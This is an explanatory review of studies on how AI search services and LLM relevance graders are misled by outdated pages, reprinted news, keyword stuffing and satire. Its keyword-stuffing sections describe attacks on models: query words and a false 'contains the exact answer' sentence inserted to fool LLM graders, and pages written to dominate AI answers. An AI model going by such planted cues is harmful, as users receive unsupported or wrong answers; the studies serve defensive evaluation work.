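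To find where models went wrong, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then asked the model again, giving it only the correct pages. If it now succeeded, they added the other pages from its original search and asked once more. Among the failures they reviewed, 88.9% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro involved an error after retrieval. Poor searches or missing evidence contributed to 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively, and a failure could involve both kinds of problem. The samples were small, as the percentages and significance tests are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The team had already excluded cases in which the benchmark's own answer was wrong. Most of those answers were wrong because the facts had changed since they were written.

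Both studies found that models often fail even when the right page is among their search results. Walters and colleagues emphasise pages that the model never opens, while Hu and colleagues emphasise poor reasoning about conflicting evidence. The two explanations may overlap, because Hu and colleagues counted a page as retrieved if its address appeared in the results, even if the model hadn't opened it. But when they repeated the tests and told the model to open the pages, it still failed, so unopened pages probably don't explain all of the errors.

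Hu and colleagues also measured the harm outdated pages do when the current page is present. With only the correct pages, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding up to 20 outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%. When about half of the added pages were instead recent pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States rather than the world, accuracy fell to 55.6%.

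This loss of about six points from outdated pages is small compared with the results of Ahmed and colleagues, whose models received only the outdated document. Outdated pages seem to do most of their damage when no newer page appears with them. Earlier benchmarks could miss the harder cases. *HoH* (2025), the first large test of the harm from outdated documents, has 96,124 question-answer pairs, but Hu and colleagues found that nearly all of its misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could do well by always choosing the newest.

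### What helps, and by how much

The evidence for opening the page is strongest for facts that a current page states plainly. In the sports test, putting the page in the prompt removed all of gemma-4-31b's errors and half of qwen3-8b's. That is a best case, since somebody had already chosen the right page. Opening the old PayPal article would have helped Luna little unless it had also checked the date and looked for something newer.

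Dates offer only limited protection against outdated pages. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and a current date that fell either before or after its advice had lapsed, and the models' answers changed only slightly. When they explicitly stated in the prompt when the advice had stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and a large Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. But few web pages include an expiry date for their content. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of correct answers lost to outdated documents by 4.6–10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

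The model also has to use the right date. Zhou and colleagues saw agents find the date of a past event and then treat it as today's. A page's fetch date can cause a similar mistake, because a page fetched today may contain text from years ago. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), models received an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and an invented fetch date. One fetch date matched the date in the question and the other was a day later. Moving the matching date from the newer version to the older one lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 37.6–51.4 points, and telling them to ignore fetch dates barely helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 largely avoided this error, losing at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. Developers who give weaker models the fetch date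 to guard against stale copies might make the answers worse.

The position of today's date in the prompt also matters. When Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and switched reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. When they put an "as of" date in the question and switched reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Users can therefore get some protection by writing the date in the question.

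More elaborate processing of search results has done little to help with outdated pages. Hu and colleagues tried reranking pages, filtering them with a reasoning model, and extracting candidate answers to compare. When the only distractors were outdated pages, these methods changed accuracy by between about −6 and +4 points.

Repeating the question helps in a minority of cases. A search agent may read thousands of words between receiving a question and answering it. Walters and colleagues reran 157 checks in which a model had failed to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, this time repeating the full prompt after each opened page. The models got 41 right (26.1%), including three of Luna's nine and one of gemma-4-31b's 22. Because the team reran only failed checks, some of the 41 may be right by chance, and the test can't show whether repeating the prompt would turn correct answers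 into wrong ones.

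## Reprinted news counted as independent confirmation

Five websites support a claim better than one does if each found it out separately. Often, though, they have all published the same report, which makes the claim look better supported than it is. The Cwmbran roundabout story had appeared on at least three sites by the time Google's AI Overview repeated it, and every version came from the same joke.

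News outlets reuse each other's work for ordinary commercial reasons. A wire service such as Reuters or the Associated Press (AP) writes a story once and sells it to many newspapers. A company that owns several local papers may run the same article in all of them. Syndication deals let outlets reprint columns or radio reports from elsewhere, and newspapers often print press releases with few changes. Some websites also copy articles automatically (scraping), often without permission.

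Journalists have a two-source rule for this reason. It counts the people or organisations that got the information independently, not the papers that printed it. Similarly, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study and treat the study as the unit of evidence.

### Why three copies are worth one report

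Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a news site reports it. If such a report is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds triple to 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 3/7, or about 43%.

Two more sites now print the same report. A reader who takes them for separate investigations triples the odds twice more:

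1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4

That is 27 chances in 31, or 87%. With ten copies, the same reader would be more than 99.99% sure, although nobody had checked anything since the first report.

The mistake is multiplying the odds again for each reprint. The original report justified a factor of three because a reporter was more likely to write it if the claim was true. A newspaper that buys stories from a wire service is about as likely to print this one whether it is true or false, because it relies on the wire service to have checked it. The reprint therefore multiplies the odds by about one, and the reader's estimate should stay at 43%.

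Many reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. For example, a reporter who rewrites a wire story may phone one more witness. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact formulas for a simple version of this case, in which several reports pass on what one source said about a yes-or-no question and each may get it wrong. The model measures dependence as the correlation between the reports being correct, which runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for copies.

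The example above fits this model if each report is right 75% of the time. Three agreeing reports should then make the reader 87% confident if the correlation between them is 0, 60% if it is 0.3, 50% if it is 0.6 and 43% if it is 1. So even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the confidence that the second and third reports seem to add.

### Finding copies by matching text

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measures how common copying is in a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from CC-News, a public archive. The articles appeared at 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Checking every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the paper uses a standard shortcut for finding near-duplicates.

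The software first cuts the opening 2,000 characters of each article into shingles, which are overlapping runs of five words. "The mayor of Lima resigned on Tuesday evening" contains four of them. To compare two texts, the software divides the number of shingles they share by the total number of distinct shingles across both, a ratio called the Jaccard similarity. Changing "evening" to "night" alters only the last shingle, so the two versions share three shingles out of five and score 0.6. The team also used 0.6 as its threshold for counting two articles as near-copies.

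A method called MinHash reduces the computation needed to compare articles. A hash function turns every shingle into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each article. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with 64 different functions and uses the share of matches to estimate the similarity. It then groups articles whose lists of numbers partly match, compares only the likely pairs, and joins near-copies into chains.

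The detector linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 12,243 chains involved just two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten. The share changed only slightly with the threshold, to 19.9% at 0.5 and 17.4% at 0.7. The real share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and the detector could not match an article whose copies were outside the sample.

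The team examined 150 linked pairs and found 27 false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Of the correct matches, 52 came from wire stories, 40 from shared ownership, 22 from syndication, 8 from press releases and 1 from an aggregator. An AI assistant drafted the labels for these pairs, and two of the authors partly checked them. Deleting lines that occurred in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97% and left the 18.9% figure unchanged.

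Rewording is a bigger problem for this method. If someone changes "resigned" to "quit" in the sentence about the mayor, all four shingles change and the similarity falls to zero. The detector found 92% of the reprints that the team had trimmed the way newspapers trim wire copy, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models.

It also misses rewrites by people. The team collected pairs of differently worded articles about the same event, and two authors labeled them. They agreed that the articles in 100 pairs were reported independently and that those in 63 pairs shared a source. Because the team selected these pairs, the proportion is a poor guide to news in general, but the result does show that different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting.

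### Copies in the answers of AI search services

AI search services cite copies of reprinted news as if they were separate support. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from Tencent. In 85 of them (33.2%), the several web addresses cited for the main claim all traced back to one origin.

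All 256 answers had already passed an automatic correctness check, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The answers still mislead readers, who see three links and overestimate how well the answer is supported. The figure describes one product, and other services may do better or worse.

An older test shows how copies can displace the original. In February 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results. Their Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) report, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), found that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

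Copies were one of several causes. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The free version cited an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News reprint of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler. The test repeated and extended the Tow Center's November 2024 study of ChatGPT, which had also found misleading attributions to syndicated content.

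The products behind those error rates have changed a lot since. The USA Today case probably has a more lasting cause, because a publisher that blocks a crawler removes only its own version and leaves the reprints available. A reprint may also keep an error that the publisher later corrects, in which case even a fresh fetch of the reprint would return the wrong text.

### Whether models count the copies

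To find out whether copies make models more confident, Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge claims about people who don't exist. A typical claim was that somebody called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The prompt contained one or more one-sentence reports from invented outlets such as the Metro Tribune, and the model had to answer "True" or "False". This table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

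| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

A model that counted a report and its copies as one source would have the same figure in the first two columns. For Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two figures were far apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could add few acceptances. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro may be due to chance, since 22 claims moved from rejected to accepted and 12 moved the other way.

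The forced choice between "True" and "False" doesn't explain the jump. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for 68% of the claims with one report but only 4% of those with three copies. Prior knowledge gave some protection. Of the false claims about facts the models could already know, phi4 accepted 7% without any report and 24% after three copies.

Acceptance depended on the outlets' names as well as on repetition. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models accepted more claims when the copies appeared under different names, as reprints on the web usually do.

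Acceptance fell when the number of copies rose from three to ten. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but without those it still accepted only 61%.

The note about a shared source had no reliable effect on the two small models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have returned to the 64% it gave a single report, but it rejected every claim, including true ones about invented people. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so every time. The note seems to have worked as a warning about the reports, so correctly labelling a wire story could make such a model reject accurate news.

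These numbers don't transfer directly to AI search. The experimenters planted the claims, the reports had no surrounding article, and two of the four judges were small, compressed models. The judges also accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, because they had only the reports to go on. The experiment measures how repetition changes acceptance, not how often news readers receive false answers.

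### Newer models and exact answers

Shao and colleagues tested more recent models on 2,976 problems with a known correct probability. Each problem had two sources with three reports each. The prompt specified which reports shared a source, how reliable a report was (65%) and how strongly the reports depended on one another. The researchers compared each model's answers with the exact ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted, giving a source's three fully dependent reports the weight of about 2.9 reports when they were worth only one. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability whatever the reports contained.

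The best models can therefore do the arithmetic when they are given the exact dependence between reports, which nobody supplies on the web. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, the team replaced the exact dependence with a verbal description. Both models had matched the full-information answer in all 998 cases, but with only the description, Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had the numbers, and both still gave dependent reports less weight.

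Recognising a shared origin may not be enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* asked models in separate calls whether medical reports came from the same trial and how well the reports supported a claim. Models that recognised the shared trial could still overestimate how well its reports supported the claim.

### Where the experiments disagree

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, January 2026) found that rewordings of one passage can sway a model more than different passages do. The study used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with web passages on both sides. Each of four models first answered without evidence, then received up to ten passages that opposed its answer. These were either different passages or rewordings of a single one.

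Rewordings changed more answers than different passages did in every model. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed 76.5% of its answers with rewordings and 67.6% with different passages, while Llama-3.1-70B changed 69.8% and 62.9%. However, different passages worked better on the Llama model when there were only one or two. When the prompt began with one passage on each side, repetition had less effect, and different passages influenced the Llama model more than rewordings did. Rewordings were still sometimes stronger for smaller models.

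*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, August 2026) found nearly the opposite. It used 1,900 questions about fictional events, so the models could not already know the answers, and every document supported the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it and 71.6% with five rewordings. With five documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8% correctly. The other three models also gained from variety but little or nothing from repetition.

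Most of this conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Ross and colleagues tested whether a model could find an uncontested fact in documents it had been told to use. A second copy of a document gives the model no new way to find the fact, but a differently worded document might state it more clearly. Naphade and Metales and colleagues tested whether a model would accept a claim that it doubted or knew nothing about. In that situation, the model can mistake repetition for confirmation. An AI search service faces both tasks, depending on whether the pages it retrieves agree and whether the user is asking if something is true.

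The results on rewording are harder to reconcile. Identical copies persuaded Llama 3.2 more than differently worded reports did, but the reverse was true for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Naphade compared rewordings to passages with different evidence, but not to identical copies. A language model wrote the rewordings, which may have made rough web text easier to follow. The passages had no web addresses or dates, so the models had no direct sign that the different ones came from different publishers.

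The studies also differ on repetition from a single outlet, which had no effect on Llama 3.2 in the judge experiment. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), models had to choose between conflicting claims from more and less credible sources, and repeating the less credible source's information could reverse their preference. The results may differ because the repeated claim in this study competed with another claim instead of standing alone.

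### Removing or discounting copies

One remedy is to remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues simulated a model that keeps learning from news and uses a second model as a judge to decide which claims to learn. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies. When they showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain instead of every report, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell from 57% to 33% for phi4, from 56% to 35% for Llama 3.2, from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on average.

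The remaining errors come partly from missed copies. If the detector has a 92% chance of catching each copy, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The judge then sees two reports that appear independent.

To catch rewordings, the team added a test that treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, figures and quotations are missing from the earlier one. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent pairs. But it caught only 17% of the same-source pairs that occur naturally in the news, which are the ordinary case on the web. This is probably because journalists who rewrite a wire story add names and figures of their own.

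The team then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on the text. With one report per chain, phi4's acceptance of copied false claims fell from 57% to 9%, and its acceptance of reworded ones fell from 67% to 14%. The figure for copies overstates the improvement, because the text detector had found the chains used in the test. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 points, because it had relied on repetition for those too.

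The design also gave the false claims far more copies than most of the true ones, as a deliberate campaign might. But outlets reprint a wire story containing an honest mistake the same way they reprint an accurate one, so removing copies should lower a model's confidence in both. That corrects the double counting but won't help the model tell which story is true.

Telling a model to count each source once can make a good model worse. When Shao and colleagues gave this instruction for reports that shared a source but erred independently, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it and discarded useful evidence. Their answers went from almost exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. Haiku 5.5 also got worse in that case, but it improved when the reports were fully dependent. The researchers also tried a gentler note, explaining that copies add nothing and that how much different reports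 from one source add depends on how they arose. This did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku less than the strict rule did when the dependence was high.

Training may help models choose better citations. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to score how well an answer used its sources, then used those scores to train Qwen3-8B on fixed search results. With a separate model as judge, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that passed the check for independent sources rose from 31% to 62%. But when all the retrieved pages share one origin, an answer can pass only by presenting copies as separate sources, so some of the gain could come from answers that do this.

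Other clues to a shared origin don't depend on wording. Metales and colleagues suggest agency credits, ownership records and publication times, though software that converts web pages to text often deletes the credit line. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier work that detects copying between websites from the errors they share. Two sites may agree on a correct date because both checked it, but if they give the same wrong date, one probably copied the other or both used the same source. The method works best when sites make many checkable statements, and a short news story may contain too few.

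## Keyword stuffing and judgements of relevance

Keyword stuffing can make a page look more relevant than it is. A plumber with one van might list forty towns at the foot of a web page, hoping that a search for any of them will find it. The plumber wrote the list only for search engines, but a language model may now read it too when judging whether the page helps someone who asked about one of those towns.

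### How ranking systems respond to repeated words

Site owners used keyword stuffing to manipulate early search systems, as Tamber and Lin (2025) note in *Illusions of Relevance*. A simple word-matching system scores a page by counting how often the query's words occur on it, giving rare words more weight. If "plumber" appears ten times on one page and once on another, the first page scores ten times as much for that word.

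BM25, a word-matching formula that researchers still use as a baseline, limits this reward. With common settings, a word that occurs *f* times on a page of average length earns its weight multiplied by

2.2 × *f* / (*f* + 1.2)

BM25 multiplies a word's weight by 1.00 if the word occurs once, 1.38 if it occurs twice and 1.96 if it occurs ten times, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. It also lowers the scores of long pages. Repeating a word therefore soon adds little to a page's score, but a new word can still add close to its full weight, as each extra town on the plumber's list does when somebody searches for that town.

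Many newer systems rank pages with embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and the system looks for pages whose numbers are close to the query's. This lets a search for "car repair" find a page about mending vehicles, but repetition still helps a page rank higher. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that a document's score rose as it repeated the name in the query and fell as the document got longer. This is probably because the model compresses the whole text into one list of numbers. Each repeat of the name moves that list closer to the query's, and unrelated text moves it further away.

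The team then combined several of these features. One query asked who published the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. One document repeated the title and mentioned the game's mixed reviews, but didn't name the publisher. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of text about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrieval models ranked the document with the answer higher only 0.4–8.0% of the time. Ordinary pages should rarely produce such extreme results, because the team deliberately surrounded the answer with irrelevant text.

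Tamber and Lin tested repetition more directly. They put the query at the start of unrelated passages and counted how often these passages reached the top five results:

| Ranking model | Type | Query inserted once | Query inserted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Embedding model | 1.6% | 42.9% |
| E5-base, fine-tuned | Embedding model | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| MiniLM | Reranker | 36.9% | 50.9% |
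| MonoT5-base | Reranker | 26.6% | 61.2% |

A reranker reorders a short list of candidates that a faster system has already found. In this test, passages competed against about a hundred others in the rerankers but against the whole collection in the embedding models, so results for the two kinds of model aren't directly comparable. When the passage was a meaningless string of words, adding three copies of the query put it in BGE-base's top five 74.6% of the time.

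AI search services often reword a user's question before searching, which may weaken the effect. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the queries for six retrieval models. This cut the average strength of four biases, including the preference for repeated names, by 54%. However, rewriting failed when a document combined several of the features the retrievers were biased towards.

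### Language models as graders

To test a search engine, developers need someone to grade the passages it returns. Language models now do some of this grading because they are cheaper than people. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in December 2024, reports the first clear test of whether keyword stuffing fools these models. The paper's subtitle is an example of keyword stuffing and includes the query "best café near me".

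The team started with 4,222 passages that human judges had graded for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations. The judges gave a passage 0 if it was unrelated to the query, 1 if it was related but gave no answer, 2 if it gave an answer that was unclear or hidden among other material, and 3 if it was devoted to the query and contained the exact answer.

The human judges rated 33% of the passages 2 or 3. GPT-4 gave those ratings to 53% with the simplest prompt, and Cohere's Command-R+ gave them to 84%. The human judges agreed with only 56% of GPT-4's decisions that a passage was relevant, but with 92% of its rejections. The passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

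This suggested that the words themselves were misleading the models, so the team inserted them into worthless text. Some passages were 100 random words from a collection of American English. Others were real passages that both the human judges and the model had rejected. The team inserted either the whole query at one random point or each of its words at a separate point, which gave four conditions. For the query "do goldfish grow", a random passage with the whole query might include:

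> painted against the nine committee do goldfish grow harbour seldom of lecture under

With the query's words scattered, the same passage might read:

> painted grow against the nine committee harbour do seldom of goldfish lecture under

Neither passage says anything about goldfish, so the correct grade is 0.

Nine models graded the passages: Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, Command-R and Command-R+, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each used three prompts. The basic prompt described the scale and asked for a number, and another also asked for an explanation. The last told the model to imagine writing a report, and to rate how well the passage matched the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it was before giving a final grade.

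With the basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of the random-word passages containing the whole query as perfectly relevant, or about 14 of 53 passages, one per query. Scattering the query's words caused fewer errors, as did using either of the two longer prompts. Real but irrelevant passages caused more errors than random words, though GPT-4 usually gave them a grade of only 1. Most of the other models were also susceptible to some degree, but GPT-4o resisted well, particularly when the rest of the passage was nonsense.

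The team also added a sentence stating that the passage contained the exact answer. This false claim misled the models less than the query's words did. In passages of random words, it had no effect on any large model except Command-R+. Alaofi and colleagues point out that matching words influence people too.

### What still inflates the grades

A passage that contains a query's words is often related to its subject too. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these two properties in tests of four small open-weight models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B). On ordinary TREC passages, the models graded higher than the human judges 45–67% of the time and lower only 5–12% of the time. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a developer couldn't use confidence to filter out the bad grades.

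The team then took passages that both the human judges and the models had rejected, and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the additions and their effects were:

| Cue | Text added | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning without the query's words | A statement that "orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| The query's words without an answer | A statement that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | About as high as for a real answer with Gemma; mostly 0 with Qwen |
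| The bare query | "do goldfish grow" | Mostly 3 with Gemma; Mistral and Qwen largely resisted |

Gemma therefore gave a higher grade to a passage that repeated the question than to one that answered it. The researchers think the models undervalued the real answers because those answers lacked the query's words. This criticism may be a little harsh, since a grade of 2 on the TREC scale is meant for an answer hidden among other material, and these answers were placed on top of irrelevant passages.

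Length had a separate effect. When the team shortened passages without changing their meaning, all four models graded them lower. Lengthening a passage tended to raise a low grade but could reduce a high one. Embedding models instead give higher scores to short texts, so a long stuffed page may do worse in an embedding search than with a language model that grades the results.

Keyword stuffing also affects larger open models. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted the query into TREC passages and compared the models' grades with human ones. False positives rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B, though elsewhere the paper gives starting rates of 19% and 23%. A Vietnamese translation of the query raised the rates to 31% and 36%, so the models must respond to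 more than matching letters. Unlike in the 2024 test, an explicit English instruction had a larger effect than the query, raising false positives to 69% and 54%.

In Tamber and Lin's tests, GPT-4o again resisted keyword stuffing. It gave a relevance score of 2 or 3 to at most 1% of unrelated passages, even when the query or its keywords were repeated three times. Llama-3.1-8B was usually almost as resistant, but it gave a score of 2 or higher to 22.3% of meaningless passages with keywords at the end. None of these studies tested the largest current models, but extrapolating from GPT-4o's results suggests that those models would also do well.

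In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) used whole Wikipedia articles with nothing inserted. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly judged about 70% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly to be relevant. But its relevance estimates correlated only weakly with the articles' BM25 scores (0.26 and 0.28 on two sets of queries). They conclude, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues, that matching words were not a strong cause of the errors.

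The two findings can be reconciled. Search systems had already ranked these articles highly, so most of them probably shared many words with the query, and a feature that nearly all the articles share can't explain much of the difference between them. Query words scattered through an article are also a weaker cue than the whole query. Still, the result is a good reason not to blame every false positive on vocabulary. GPT-4.1-mini, a stricter grader, wrongly accepted only 20–22% of the same irrelevant articles, but it also rejected 28–39% of the relevant ones.

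### From a wrong grade to a wrong answer

In most of these experiments the models were evaluating search results, so a wrong grade didn't change the answer anyone received. It could change answers in a service that uses a language model to choose or reorder pages before answering. Alaofi and colleagues also warn of a slower effect, in which developers who train a ranking system on inflated grades may teach it the same bias.

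Suppose someone asks an AI search service for a plumber in Otley who works on Sundays. A plumbing firm's page that lists forty towns ranks well because it contains "Otley", "plumber" and "Sundays", and the relevance grader keeps it for the same reason. The answering model then recommends the firm and links to the page, which says that the firm works on Sundays and includes Otley in its list. The firm may never have taken a job in Otley. Both details in the answer come from the page, so checking the citation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

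*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) examined which paragraphs models believed. Every model except GPT-4 was much more likely to believe a paragraph if its embedding was close to the question's. Word overlap with the question had a weaker effect, and readability had none. The features that help a page rank may therefore also help it persuade the model that reads it.

A page that matches the question but doesn't answer it does harm by taking the place of a page that would have helped, even if it doesn't add a false belief. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o the document with the answer, it got 93.6% of the questions right. When they gave it the repetitive document instead, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached with no document.

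Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) followed the whole path from ranking to answer in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions and ten Google results for each, then had GPT-5-nano write 20 more pages per question in the role of a search optimisation specialist. The model combined material from the Google results and worked in their most distinctive keywords. The researchers added these pages one at a time and recorded which pages reached the top ten and which ones the answering model cited:

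| Ranker | Optimised share of all pages | Share of top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| Language model | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

The optimised pages displaced most of the originals, yet the answers were about as accurate as before. This is less surprising given that 67% of the optimised pages agreed with the reference answer, compared with 52% of the originals. A page that ranks well for the wrong reason does little harm to accuracy if it is correct. But the new pages all drew on the same ten results, so citing several of them, like citing several reprints, doesn't provide independent support for an answer. The experiment is also weak evidence about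 older keyword stuffing, because a list of forty towns is very different from a fluent article.

### Evidence from real pages

Measurements on real stuffed pages are scarce, but the best one available, from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), suggests that stuffing makes a page less likely to be retrieved. The paper mainly studies deliberate manipulation. To choose features for their test pages, the team first looked at existing pages that ChatGPT's search had or had not retrieved for 282 difficult research questions. ChatGPT labelled each page for 15 features, including keyword stuffing, which the team defined as unnaturally heavy repetition of the main search terms.

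After adjusting for the other 14 features, the team found that the odds of retrieval for a stuffed page were 0.37 times those for a page without stuffing. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.97), and the result (p = 0.043) would not be significant after correcting for testing 15 features. For citation, the interval was 0.13 to 4.18, so the data don't show whether stuffing helps or hurts once ChatGPT has retrieved a page.

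The choice of pages limits the result further. People had listed every page in the retrieval comparison because it helped answer the questions, so probably few of the pages were spam. The questions were also obscure puzzles, such as identifying a football match from its yellow cards and substitutions, and few site owners stuff pages with keywords for searches like that. A search for a local plumber would be a better test.

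The laboratory and field results don't necessarily conflict. The experiments tested single ranking models with no spam filter, whereas a commercial search engine can demote a stuffed page before any language model reads it. None of these studies counted the wrong answers that real stuffed pages cause, so the size of the problem for users is unknown.

### Pages written to win AI answers

Optimisation for AI answers makes such pages harder to classify. The plumber might replace the list of towns with a short summary, some figures on response times and a link to a trade body, after reading in a guide that AI systems tend to cite pages with these features. Everything on the new page is true, and it is more useful than the old one. But because the plumber wrote the new page for AI systems, only the old one counts as a benign web artifact, even though it is more likely to mislead.

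The term "generative engine optimisation" covers both honest and dishonest practices. Guerra and colleagues use it for choices about how to write and structure a page, some of which any careful writer might make. In their data, accurate technical terms and statistics each roughly doubled the odds that ChatGPT would retrieve a page, and citations within the text raised the odds by about a third. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) uses the term for coordinated efforts by commercial operators to plant fake content, such as invented customer reviews of invented brands.

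The intent behind old-fashioned keyword stuffing is easier to guess than that behind a summary or a few statistics. If the retrieval result holds up, repeating search terms is a poor way to get into ChatGPT's answers, and someone who had studied the subject would use another method. A page that still lists forty towns was therefore more likely written for a search engine, unless its owner assumed that keyword stuffing would also work on AI systems.

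## Satire, bylines and shared names in AI search answers

A page that closely matches a question can still mislead if the text is a joke, a name on the page belongs to the author rather than the subject, or the story concerns a different person with the same surname. People usually recognize these cases from the name of the site, the layout, or what they already know. AI search services failed to do so in three well-known incidents, two of which led to false accusations of sex crimes.

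### Rocks and glue

Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon shared odd answers. When someone asked how many rocks to eat, the overview recommended at least one small rock a day. PC Gamer and Fortune (2024) traced this advice to an article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper.

Satire of this kind imitates the serious writing it mocks, so the publication's name is often the clearest sign that it is a joke. The address of the page Google used didn't include that name. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post published about two weeks after the launch, explains that a geological software company had also published the satire on its website, and that the overview linked to that copy. Advice about rocks might even look expert on a geology site. Google didn't say whether the copy credited The Onion. If it did, either the credit was lost when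 software converted the page to text, or the model received it and failed to conclude that the text was satire.

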